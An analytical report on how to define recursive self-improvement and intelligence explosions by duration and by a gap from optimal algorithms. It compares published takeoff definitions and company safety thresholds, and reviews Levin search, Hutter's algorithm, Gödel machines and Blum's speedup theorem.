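# Defining recursive self-improvement by how long an intelligence explosion lasts and how near its algorithms come to optimal

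## The two-part definition and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, with or without human involvement, and each gain increases the capacity to make further gains. If this feedback is strong enough, it may produce an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI capability. Researchers have discussed this possibility since the 1960s, usually without specifying how fast the growth would be or where it would stop.

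One way to define a recursively self-improving AGI precisely is by its results. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks.) An AGI qualifies if the intelligence explosion it causes finishes within a stated time (the duration test) and leaves algorithms that are close to the best possible for each unit of computation (the optimality test). An explosion could pass one test and fail the other, for example by ending within a month but leaving very wasteful algorithms, or by taking a century to get close to the best possible ones. The definition doesn't imply that any AI will ever meet it, and it is strict enough that perhaps none will.

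This two-part definition has no obvious canonical source. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of RSI and related terms from 28 publications, the oldest from 1965, and none of them combines a time limit with near-optimal algorithms.

### Where the idea and the name come from

The oldest entry in that list, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), is the usual starting point. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the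 philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good left implicit that each new system would go on to build a better one.

Good's argument contains the feedback but neither of the two tests, since he gave no time limit and no end point. He also did not distinguish better thinking from more machinery. His answer to the worry that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement was that it could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

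The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Ord and Cunningham trace it to different works by Yudkowsky. Ord credits *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length text on making advanced AI benevolent, while Cunningham credits a chapter published in 2007. The opening pages of the 2001 text include "recursive self-enhancement" in a list of several reasons why AI might pass the human level "very quickly by the standards of human timescales", with extra hardware as a separate item.

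Many things improve themselves without doing so recursively. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives human history as an example. People improve themselves by passing on knowledge and tools, but they do it with the same brains they had fifty thousand years ago. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes recursive improvement as getting "better at getting better". He contrasts this with running a compiler-like program, which makes other programs faster, on its own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the next 3%, and after a few more the gains reach zero.

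Yampolskiy reserves "RSI" for systems whose improvement doesn't fizzle out this way. Ord uses the term very inclusively, covering cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon dwindle. The inclusive sense works better with the two tests because it leaves speed and extent open, so the tests can specify them explicitly.

Yampolskiy also comes closest to combining the two parts of the definition. He asks whether an RSI process would take seconds, days, years or more to start hitting the physical limits of computation. But he leaves the question open, and physical limits constrain hardware as well as algorithms.

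### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. These quantities are so large that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

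Suppose a developer has enough chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It buys more, enough for 10²⁶, and meanwhile its researchers find a training method that reaches any given score with half the compute. Physical compute has grown tenfold and efficiency has doubled, so effective compute has grown twentyfold. In orders of magnitude the two gains add: 1 for the chips plus about 0.3 for the method makes 1.3. (This assumes that the new method saves the same share at every scale, which real methods need not do.)

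In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use estimates from the research group Epoch that physical training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 12.6 a year, which they round to ten. They also estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced about one jump as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

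### Three feedback loops, and why the unit matters

An AI that works on AI can increase either factor of effective compute. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, which differ in their delays and in how much they can grow before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay at present | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 12 |
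| Chip technology | The quality of chips, through design and process research | Many months to print a new stock | About 6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory | About 5 with energy captured on Earth |

The figures in the last column are very rough, and the software figure is 12 in the paper's body but 13 in its summary. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to close first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can automate their own workflows most easily. If that loop alone is strong enough, it produces a software intelligence explosion. An explosion that also requires better chips is called an AI-technology explosion, and one that requires more factories as well is called a full-stack explosion.

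Two further terms describe how a loop behaves. Generation time is the length of one turn of the loop, from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. Returns to software research, written *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also enlarges the research workforce, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

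The optimality test includes the words "for each unit of computation" to separate improvements in algorithms from gains due to chips. On the figures above, the two chip loops together could multiply effective compute by 10¹¹ without changing how any AI system learns. Such an explosion might transform the world, but its algorithms would be no less wasteful than before.

Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction, but he counts engineering a faster type of memory as recursive improvement, though not buying more memory. Under the optimality test, neither counts. Hardware and software improvements are not completely separate, however. Davidson and colleagues note that new chip designs open up software improvements specific to those designs, so the best algorithm for one kind of hardware may not be the best for another. The software ceiling, the highest efficiency that software could reach, is therefore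 always relative to particular hardware.

"Software" in their sense is also broader than "algorithms" in the everyday sense, because it includes training data. Ord treats a shortage of data as a separate limit. Anyone applying the optimality test has to decide whether a better dataset counts as a better algorithm.

### The optimality gap

How far a system stands from the ceiling can be a single number. Let *C* be the compute the system uses to reach some performance level on a stated set of tasks, and let $C^*$ be the least compute that any algorithm would need to reach the same level. The optimality gap is then

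$$G = \log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{C^*}\right)$$

The notation is specific to this report. A gap *G* of 0 means no algorithm could do the job with less compute. A gap of 1 means the system uses ten times the minimum, and a gap of 3 means it uses a thousand times the minimum. Buying chips doesn't change *G*, because the method still needs the same amount of compute.

In an example from Davidson and colleagues, the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. They estimate that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in learning, five orders of magnitude less. They then guess, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become about seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, which puts $C^*$ at 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gap is then *G* = log₁₀(10²⁹/10¹⁷) = 12. If an intelligence explosion cut the training compute needed for the same performance to 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would fall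 to 9.

Five of those 12 orders of magnitude are better supported than the other seven. If the estimate for the brain is right and its way of learning could run on a computer, $C^*$ is at most 10²⁴, so the gap is at least five orders of magnitude. The other seven rest on judgement about algorithms that nobody has seen. In general, finding a method that needs less compute proves that the gap was larger than zero, but proving that a gap is small requires ruling out every such method, known or unknown. Whether a best algorithm for general intelligence exists is a separate mathematical question.

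A halt in progress is poor evidence that the gap between an AI's algorithms and optimal ones has closed. Ord lists several ceilings at which an explosion might level off, including the limit of the algorithmic paradigm, since even an optimal neural network may fall far below the best that the same compute could achieve. The explosion might also stall earlier because of something in the AI that started it. Yampolskiy's self-applied compiler eventually stops improving, but we can't infer from this how good the resulting program is compared with the best one somebody could write.

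### What has to be settled first

Nobody can apply the definition to an actual or imagined explosion without first fixing six things:

- the event that starts the clock
- the event that stops it
- the time limit
- the set of tasks, and the level of performance on them
- the compute budget, including whether it covers training, running the system or both
- how small a gap counts as close.

The choice of starting event can matter more than the time limit. Davidson and colleagues suggest marking the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress by comparing how much progress would speed up with 1% more human researchers and with 1% more AI workers. The shift begins when the AI effect first exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They admit that the exact thresholds are arbitrary, and they think the shift could last anywhere from months to decades. An explosion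 might therefore last thirty years if measured from the start of the shift, but one year if measured from its end.

The definition also needs a rule for when the explosion ends. The rule can be based on pace. For instance, the explosion could end once efficiency is again growing no faster than it did beforehand. If the explosion ended only when the algorithms reached the ceiling, the duration test would include the optimality test, and an explosion that stalled halfway would never end.

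Davidson and colleagues call any threshold of speed "ultimately fairly arbitrary", and published time limits range from minutes to years. At the threefold yearly gain quoted above, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 25 years. Closing it in one year would take forty doublings of efficiency, or one about every nine days. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, there would be only four rounds of improvement that year, and each would have to make the software a thousand times more efficient. Changes made after training are much quicker to try, but the selected ones that Epoch studied gave gains equivalent to only 5 to 30 times the effective compute, and Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns on them. They do find it conceivable that AI progress at its fastest could double effective compute about every day, in which case forty doublings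 would take about six weeks. That is a theoretical maximum, and the time needed for training runs may well keep the real pace far below it.

The task set matters because a system can be near-optimal at one task and far from optimal at another. Yampolskiy asks how one would rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. A narrow task set makes the optimality test easier to check but less interesting to pass. The compute budget matters too, because a method that takes little compute to train may take a lot to run. The same system can then have a small gap from optimal when measured by training compute and a large one when measured by the compute needed to run it.

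### Four possible outcomes

Once those choices are in place, an explosion can be quick or slow and can end near the software ceiling or far from it.

Only a quick explosion that ends with near-optimal algorithms satisfies the definition. Among the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, the closest match is the "rapid" one, in which a software explosion gains six or more orders of magnitude within months and fast chip-driven explosions follow. Even this scenario may not qualify, because they estimate that there are about 12 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, so a gain of exactly six would leave the final system using a million times the minimum compute.

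In the paper's "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows with about nine left before the ceiling. The gain is comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but happens in a short time, so an explosion can fail the optimality test by a wide margin and still matter a great deal to people living through it.

Efficiency could approach the ceiling slowly, with no acceleration, if it kept tripling each year for 25 years. Most people would hesitate to call that an explosion, and if the time limit is a year or two, it fails the duration test however good the final algorithms are.

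In the remaining case, growth is slow and the algorithms stay far from optimal. The "gradual" scenario could end this way. In that scenario, software and chip design are too weak to sustain acceleration by themselves, and growth starts at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up only as robots build more factories. Growth may still eventually become extremely fast, with effective compute doubling every few months or less, and most of that growth could come from chips.

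## How published definitions start, stop and limit the clock

People who define an intelligence explosion usually specify how fast it is but say little about where it ends. Some people use "RSI" without specifying any speed or duration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, applies the term to AI systems that increasingly help improve their successors, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Such a process could take a month or a century. OpenAI has also written that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", a line that appears in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This describes how much of the work humans still do, not how fast AI improves.

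Definitions that include a clock use it to measure the time between two capability milestones, the speed of progress compared with some past rate, or the time until progress stops. The same explosion can be short by one of these measures and long by another.

### Time between two milestones

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level, by how long it would last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The duration matters because governments would have time to debate and pass laws during a slow takeoff, while a fast one may be over before anyone decides how to respond. The classes leave gaps, so a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them.

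In "foom", an extreme scenario that Yudkowsky popularised, an AI goes from the ability of a single person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

Milestones are hard to date because AI doesn't reach the human level at everything at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that systems could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before they do so generally. If "human-level" means matching people at every intellectual task, an AI may be far better than people at all the other tasks by the time it masters the last one, and a takeoff timed from that day will be very short. If matching people at most tasks is enough, the same takeoff began years earlier. Intermediate milestones, like those in the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), help a little, but each one still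 needs a date.

Milestones also don't measure algorithmic efficiency. A company might get from human-level AI to superintelligence just by adding chips, or it might get there with better algorithms, which keep improving for another decade after the clock stops.

### Speed compared with the past

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner puts the normal rate of algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude a decade. Once AI can do AI research, he argues, it could probably make a decade's progress in a year or less. He considers this tenfold speed-up a conservative estimate, given roughly a million times more research effort. But he doesn't expect an overnight explosion, because the automated researchers would have no more compute for their experiments than human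 researchers do.

He starts the clock late, at full automation. He thinks the last 10% of an AI researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and that a year or two could pass between the first rough automated researchers and full automation. Starting the clock at the rough version would therefore make the explosion last two or three years instead of one.

Aschenbrenner gives no stopping point either. He expects AI to advance five orders of magnitude in the year, and he accepts that upper limits exist somewhere beyond that. He thinks they are not close because the last decade brought roughly five orders of magnitude, so at least another decade's worth is probably available. If the room is 12 orders of magnitude, as Davidson and colleagues guess, about seven would remain at the end of his year.

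Two AI companies use speed-ups in AI progress as safety thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, sets a High and a Critical threshold for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A model reaches Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). The faster pace must last for several months.

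A 2026 post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that nobody can measure OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify how long "several months" is. The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when its models can succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two months. The research organisation METR already tracks this kind of task length, so the proposed threshold would be easier to check. But it is a single milestone that doesn't measure the speed of progress, so a company could cross it after one year or after ten. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so OpenAI's wording of the threshold may change.

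According to the same post, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up where OpenAI uses a fivefold one. The 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at a year in which effective training compute grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024, or roughly a thousandfold. This measure counts chips as well as algorithms.

The choice of multiple makes a large difference. If efficiency normally triples each year, then a year at twice the normal speed multiplies it by 9, a year at five times by 243, and a year at ten times by about 59,000.

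The definition with the broadest backing comes from a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that "would otherwise take years into months or less". They add that defining it precisely "is tricky and remains an area for future work".

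They don't say when the explosion starts, though they want companies to report signs of its onset, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of efficiency gains. The starting point matters a lot in their illustrative model. AI takes over all the research at the outset, while efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months, and progress takes about 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. One could start the clock at full automation or 17 months later, when the speed is unmistakable and efficiency has already risen about 360-fold.

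They also give a necessary condition, taken from work by Cunningham and colleagues, that doesn't depend on duration. A software-driven explosion requires "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI keeps speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This distinguishes an explosion from a period in which companies only spend more, but a self-sustaining acceleration could still take decades.

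Measuring a speed-up requires a baseline, and the published definitions use different ones. OpenAI uses 2024, Anthropic's 2025 text uses 2018–2024, and Aschenbrenner uses the trend of the preceding decade. The words "would otherwise take" in Chan and colleagues' definition suggest a comparison with the rate of progress without the AI-driven acceleration. Nobody can observe that rate once AI is doing much of the work. If people updated the baseline every year, a fast but steady pace would soon stop counting as an explosion.

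Definitions also differ in what is speeding up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes general progress, with decades of scientific and technological development happening in years or months. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also concerns general progress and used a tenfold speed-up within five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. Davidson and Houlden instead count years of AI progress per year. The difference matters because AI could improve very rapidly while laboratories and factories slowed the rest of technology.

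Even for AI alone, there is no agreed unit. Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency improvements, where a new system does the same tasks with less compute, from capability improvements, where it does tasks that earlier systems couldn't. They say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh the two. OpenAI has proposed basing shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other evaluations. But Pachocki concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

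### Time until progress stops

The remaining option is to run the clock until progress stops. Yampolskiy's question about physical limits uses this endpoint, which is also the natural one for a definition that includes the optimality test.

"Running out" could mean that progress stops accelerating, slows to its old pace, or stops altogether. Progress stops accelerating once returns to software research, *r*, fall below 1, which Chan and colleagues note must happen eventually because of computational and physical limits. But progress may still be very fast at that point, and it can take a long time to slow to its old pace, and longer still to stop. An explosion that peaks after six months could take another twenty years to tail off.

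Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to the supply of better algorithms. InfoCom reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. If any halt stopped the clock, a pause ordered by a regulator would count as the end of an intelligence explosion. To avoid this, a definition would have to count only halts that persist while people and AI systems are still trying to make progress. Nobody could then confirm the end date until some time afterwards.

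### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Start | End | Time limit or speed | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeoff | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Capability |
| Foom | Ability of one person | Ability of a civilisation | Days or hours | Capability |
| Aschenbrenner | Automated AI research | None; the claim covers the first five orders of magnitude | A decade of progress in a year or less | Algorithmic progress |
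| OpenAI, Critical (speed-up version) | None | None; the speed must last several months | Five times the 2024 speed | Model generations |
| Anthropic, 2025 text | None | None | Two average years of progress in one | Effective training compute |
| Chan and colleagues | An "onset", without a threshold | None | Years of progress in months or less | AI progress, with no single unit |
| Two-part definition | Open to choice | End of the explosion, with near-optimal algorithms | Open to choice | Compute needed for fixed performance |

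The company thresholds have no end event because they are meant to trigger precautions, which requires only a starting point. They therefore can't be used to measure how long an explosion lasted.

### One trajectory, several verdicts

Suppose AI takes over all AI research on day 0. Algorithmic efficiency rises a thousandfold in the first year and another thousandfold over the next four years, then stalls three orders of magnitude below the software ceiling. The optimality gap, in orders of magnitude, is 9 at the start, 6 after one year and 3 after five.

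Suppose also that efficiency was tripling each year before day 0, and that physical compute grows 4.2-fold a year throughout, as in the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use. Tripling is a gain of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. In the first year after day 0, efficiency rises by three orders of magnitude, 6.3 times the old rate. Over the next four years it rises by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, only 1.6 times the old rate.

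| Definition | What happens in the example | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeoff | Superintelligence arrives within five years, if it arrives | Moderate, unless it takes only days or weeks |
| Foom | Efficiency rises about 14% in an average week of the first year | Almost certainly not |
| Aschenbrenner | Three of the five orders of magnitude arrive in the first year | No |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed-up version) | 6.3 times the old speed for software, 3.3 times for effective compute | Depends on the measure |
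| Anthropic, 2025 text | Effective compute grows about 4,200-fold in the first year | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Two years of software progress about every four months in the first year | Yes |
| Two-part definition | The final system uses a thousand times the minimum compute | No, unless a thousandfold gap counts as close |

The two results for OpenAI's threshold come from the same first year. Effective compute normally grows by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, of which chips supply 0.6. In the example, software gains jump to 3 while chips still supply 0.6, so the total is 3.6, or 3.3 times the usual amount. This calculation uses the estimates above because OpenAI hasn't expressed its own 2024 rate in these units. Growth in chips hasn't sped up, so including it makes the overall speed-up smaller. Whether the trajectory is above or below the safety threshold therefore depends on what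 counts as a "generational" improvement, which OpenAI hasn't defined. The trajectory might also reach Critical on day 0 by OpenAI's other route, if the automated researchers are better than the best human ones.

The explosion lasts about a year by Chan and colleagues' definition, because after that, progress that would have taken a year at the old pace takes more than seven months. If the explosion ends only when efficiency is growing no faster than before day 0, it lasts five years. It would therefore fall within a two-year limit under the first rule but exceed it under the second.

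The second thousandfold gain is as large as the first, but it barely counts under the speed-up definitions. Someone using them would report one dramatic year followed by four slightly unusual ones, even though the world would have gone through nearly 13 years of software progress in those five years.

### Whether to include near-optimality

The main argument for including the optimality test is that it gives the explosion a natural end. A fivefold threshold is arbitrary, and Anthropic's choice of twofold was no less reasonable. If the explosion ends when there are almost no algorithmic improvements left to find, its end doesn't depend on a baseline year. The test is still partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide how small a gap from optimal counts as close.

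If the algorithms are near-optimal, there can't be a second large software explosion for the same tasks on the same hardware. In the invented trajectory, the algorithms are still three orders of magnitude from optimal, so a single new idea might set off another explosion. These two situations would count as the same under a definition based only on speed.

But the optimality test builds a prediction into the definition. One of the main things people disagree about is whether AI that improves AI will get close to the best possible algorithms, and Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before the limits. If "RSI" requires getting that close, someone can argue that RSI won't happen just by arguing that progress will stall first. Someone else may expect the same stall, after a millionfold gain, and think that RSI obviously will happen. The two would be disagreeing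 only about what "RSI" means.

The definition also excludes important cases. The invented trajectory does not meet it, despite a thousandfold improvement in the first year and a millionfold improvement over five years. Chan and colleagues worry that capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, that humans could lose oversight of AI research, and that checks on power could erode. These risks depend on how quickly AI improves and how capable it becomes, not on whether some undiscovered algorithm would have been a thousand times better still.

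Timing is another difficulty. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, suggests a speed limit on capabilities growth. A regulator enforcing that limit would need to know the current rate of progress, and learning years later that the final algorithms were near-optimal wouldn't help. Even that finding could be overturned. If someone eventually found a method a thousand times more efficient, an explosion that everyone had counted as RSI would turn out never to have qualified.

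Oddly, the definition can also classify two AGIs differently even if they start out identical. Suppose one keeps improving until its algorithms are near-optimal, while the authorities in another country shut the other down after a month. Only the first causes an explosion that passes both tests, so only the first counts as a recursively self-improving AGI. A fairly simple fix is to ask what the system would do if nobody stopped it, but then applying the definition requires a forecast even after the event.

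It seems better to use speed or duration to decide whether an intelligence explosion has happened, and the optimality gap to describe how it ended. The invented trajectory would then be an explosion that lasted one year or five, depending on the stopping rule, and left a gap of three orders of magnitude. The joint definition is still useful as a name for a much stronger claim, that AI could make nearly all the possible improvements to its own algorithms within a stated time. Assessing that claim requires knowing whether a best algorithm exists.

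## What mathematics says about an optimal algorithm

For a large class of precisely stated problems, computer scientists know an algorithm that is optimal in a standard mathematical sense. It can be described on one page, but it is useless in practice because the standard sense ignores overhead too large for any computer to handle. A test of how close an algorithm is to optimal therefore needs a stricter definition of "optimal".

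The standard sense of "optimal" concerns how running time grows with input size. To sort *n* names, a simple method takes about *n*² steps and a better one about *n* log *n*. Computer scientists write these as O(*n*²) and O(*n* log *n*). This notation leaves out constant factors, so a method that takes 5*n*² steps and one that takes 10³⁰⁰*n*² steps are both O(*n*²). An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if no other algorithm is faster by more than a constant factor on large inputs, however large that factor is.

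### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method for any problem whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is an example. Finding the two primes that multiply to a given 600-digit number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply two candidates and see whether they are right. Levin search tries every possible program at once, as Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes:

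1. List all programs, written as strings of bits.
2. Give a program of *l* bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so that each extra bit halves the share.
3. Check every output that a program produces.
4. Stop at the first correct answer.

Suppose the best factoring program is *l* bits long and needs *T* steps, including the check. Levin search gives this program a share 2⁻ˡ of the time, so it finishes within 2ˡ × *T* steps, even if nobody knows which program is best. The factor 2ˡ depends on the program's length but not on the number being factored, so O-notation leaves it out and Levin search counts as optimal.

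For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹. If that program takes one second by itself, Levin search is guaranteed only to finish within about 10³⁰¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A computer a trillion trillion times faster could still need 10²⁷⁷ seconds. The guarantee therefore allows an optimality gap of 301 orders of magnitude, compared with 12 in Davidson and colleagues' example. For a program of 1,000 characters, it allows a gap of about 2,400 orders of magnitude.

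These figures are upper limits, and a short program may find the answer much sooner. For a 20-bit program, the factor is only about a million. Hutter notes that Levin search has been applied successfully "when handled with care".

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter wanted to get rid of the huge multiplying factor and to cover problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm works on "well-defined" problems, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains as those with solutions that one can formally prove correct and with provable time bounds that are quick to compute. It starts from any program known to solve the problem, however slow, and splits the computing time between three processes:

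- A tenth goes to generating every possible proof in a formal system. If a proof shows that some other program always gives the same output as the known one, within a certain time bound, that program and its bound go on a list.
- Another tenth goes to working out the listed time bounds for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on until one finishes.

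Hutter proves that the total time on an input *x* satisfies

$$\text{time}(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here *p* is any program that provably solves the problem, *t*ₚ(*x*) is its time bound, and the middle term accounts for the time needed to compute that bound. *c*ₚ and *d*ₚ depend on *p* but not on *x*. On large enough inputs the first term usually dominates, so the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that can be proved correct, which is an optimality gap of 0.7.

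This holds even if nobody has found the fastest program. Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square grids of numbers). If a method exists that provably takes about *n*² log *n* steps, his algorithm already matches it to within a factor of five on large enough matrices.

"Large enough" here means extremely large, because the constant *c*ₚ is about 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ × *l*², where *l* is now the length of the proof in bits and Hutter gives the last factor only up to a further constant. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about one line of text, the constant is roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps, and a real proof about a useful program would be far longer. Hutter calls his bounds for the constants "tremendous" and warns that O-notation can be severely misleading.

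If the optimality test measured how running time grows as inputs get larger, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of five of passing it for every well-defined problem. Humans would have reached that point in 2002, without an intelligence explosion.

### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's methods never change how they search. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, so it is the closest of the three to recursive self-improvement.

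The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It has a utility function, which scores how well things go, and axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and whatever is known about the environment. The proof searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite, made now, would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite and runs the new code, which may contain a better proof searcher.

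Leaving the code unchanged includes continuing to search, which may turn up a better rewrite later. A proof that a rewrite beats leaving the code unchanged therefore also shows that it beats waiting. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite is "globally optimal", with no risk of getting stuck on a local improvement.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that the rewrite is the best choice given the machine's axioms, its resources and the proof searcher it started with. If the machine proves that a 1% saving now is worth more than continued searching, it makes that rewrite, even if an undiscovered program would be a million times faster. The theorem therefore puts no limit on the optimality gap.

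The machine may also never rewrite anything. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and one of these could be that a certain rewrite is useful. More practically, a machine with limited resources misses every improvement whose proof it can't find in time. Its initial proof searcher is a version of Levin search, so finding a proof-writing program of 1,000 bits can again take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as running it.

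Schmidhuber says that such factors are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in Levin's and Hutter's methods, and that a Gödel machine could in principle discover how to reduce its own. This is an advantage, but the machine has to make its first discovery with the slow searcher. That first discovery is easy in toy cases, such as an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. Yampolskiy concluded in 2015 that brute-force searches of this kind, including Gödel machines, were not computationally feasible.

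### A finite budget gives the optimum a definite value

Ord argues that asymptotic analysis is very useful, even though it would disappear if we considered only inputs that fit in the observable universe. It helps us compare how methods scale, but the optimality test compares actual amounts of compute, so the constants matter.

For a finite set of inputs and a fixed performance level, an optimal algorithm exists if at least one program reaches that level. Each such program uses a whole number of operations, and any nonempty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. The smallest of these operation counts is $C^*$, the minimum compute in the definition of the optimality gap.

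Without the restriction to finitely many inputs, there may be no best algorithm. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program that solves the problem can be replaced by a much faster one, and so on without end. The speed-up can be large enough to reduce *T* steps to about log *T*.

Blum's theorem matters less for AI than it may seem to. Blum constructed his problems specially for the proof, and each faster program only has to be faster on all but finitely many inputs, so the speedup may begin only with inputs too large for any computer to store. Hutter adds that the successive programs get longer and that no algorithm can generate the whole sequence. His own method avoids the theorem by ignoring programs that lack a proof of correctness. The theorem would count against a claim that an AI had found the best algorithm for inputs of every size, but it doesn't affect a claim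 about a finite budget.

A finite task list has a different weakness, because a program can store the answers. If the tasks are 1,000 fixed exam questions, the most efficient program is a table of 1,000 answers that does almost no computation. Training compute can likewise fall to zero if the initial code may include everything that training would have taught. The test could prevent this by limiting the length of the initial program, or by drawing new tasks from a range too wide for any table to cover.

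The test should also exclude the compute used to discover the algorithm. Hutter's method is so slow because it repeats its search on every input, whereas a research project searches once. In an informal proof, Yampolskiy argues that intentional self-improvement is impossible because an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one. This ignores the difference in running time. A program might take a month to write a better program, which then solves each new problem in a second. The first program could have solved any one of those problems by writing the second program and running it, but that would have taken a month.

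He also cites a result by Mahoney on programs that improve themselves without outside input. One can describe the *n*th version completely by giving the first version and the number *n*, so the information in the software grows very slowly, at most like log *n*. This limit matters little for the optimality test, because an efficient program need not contain much information, and a long calculation can turn a slow short program into a fast short one. AI developers also give their systems new data, which the result does not allow for.

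### An optimum needs a stated set of tasks

The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, show that no search or learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program has to predict the next bit of a sequence, and all sequences are equally likely. The earlier bits then carry no information about the next one, so every method, from random guessing to a superintelligence, is right half the time on average.

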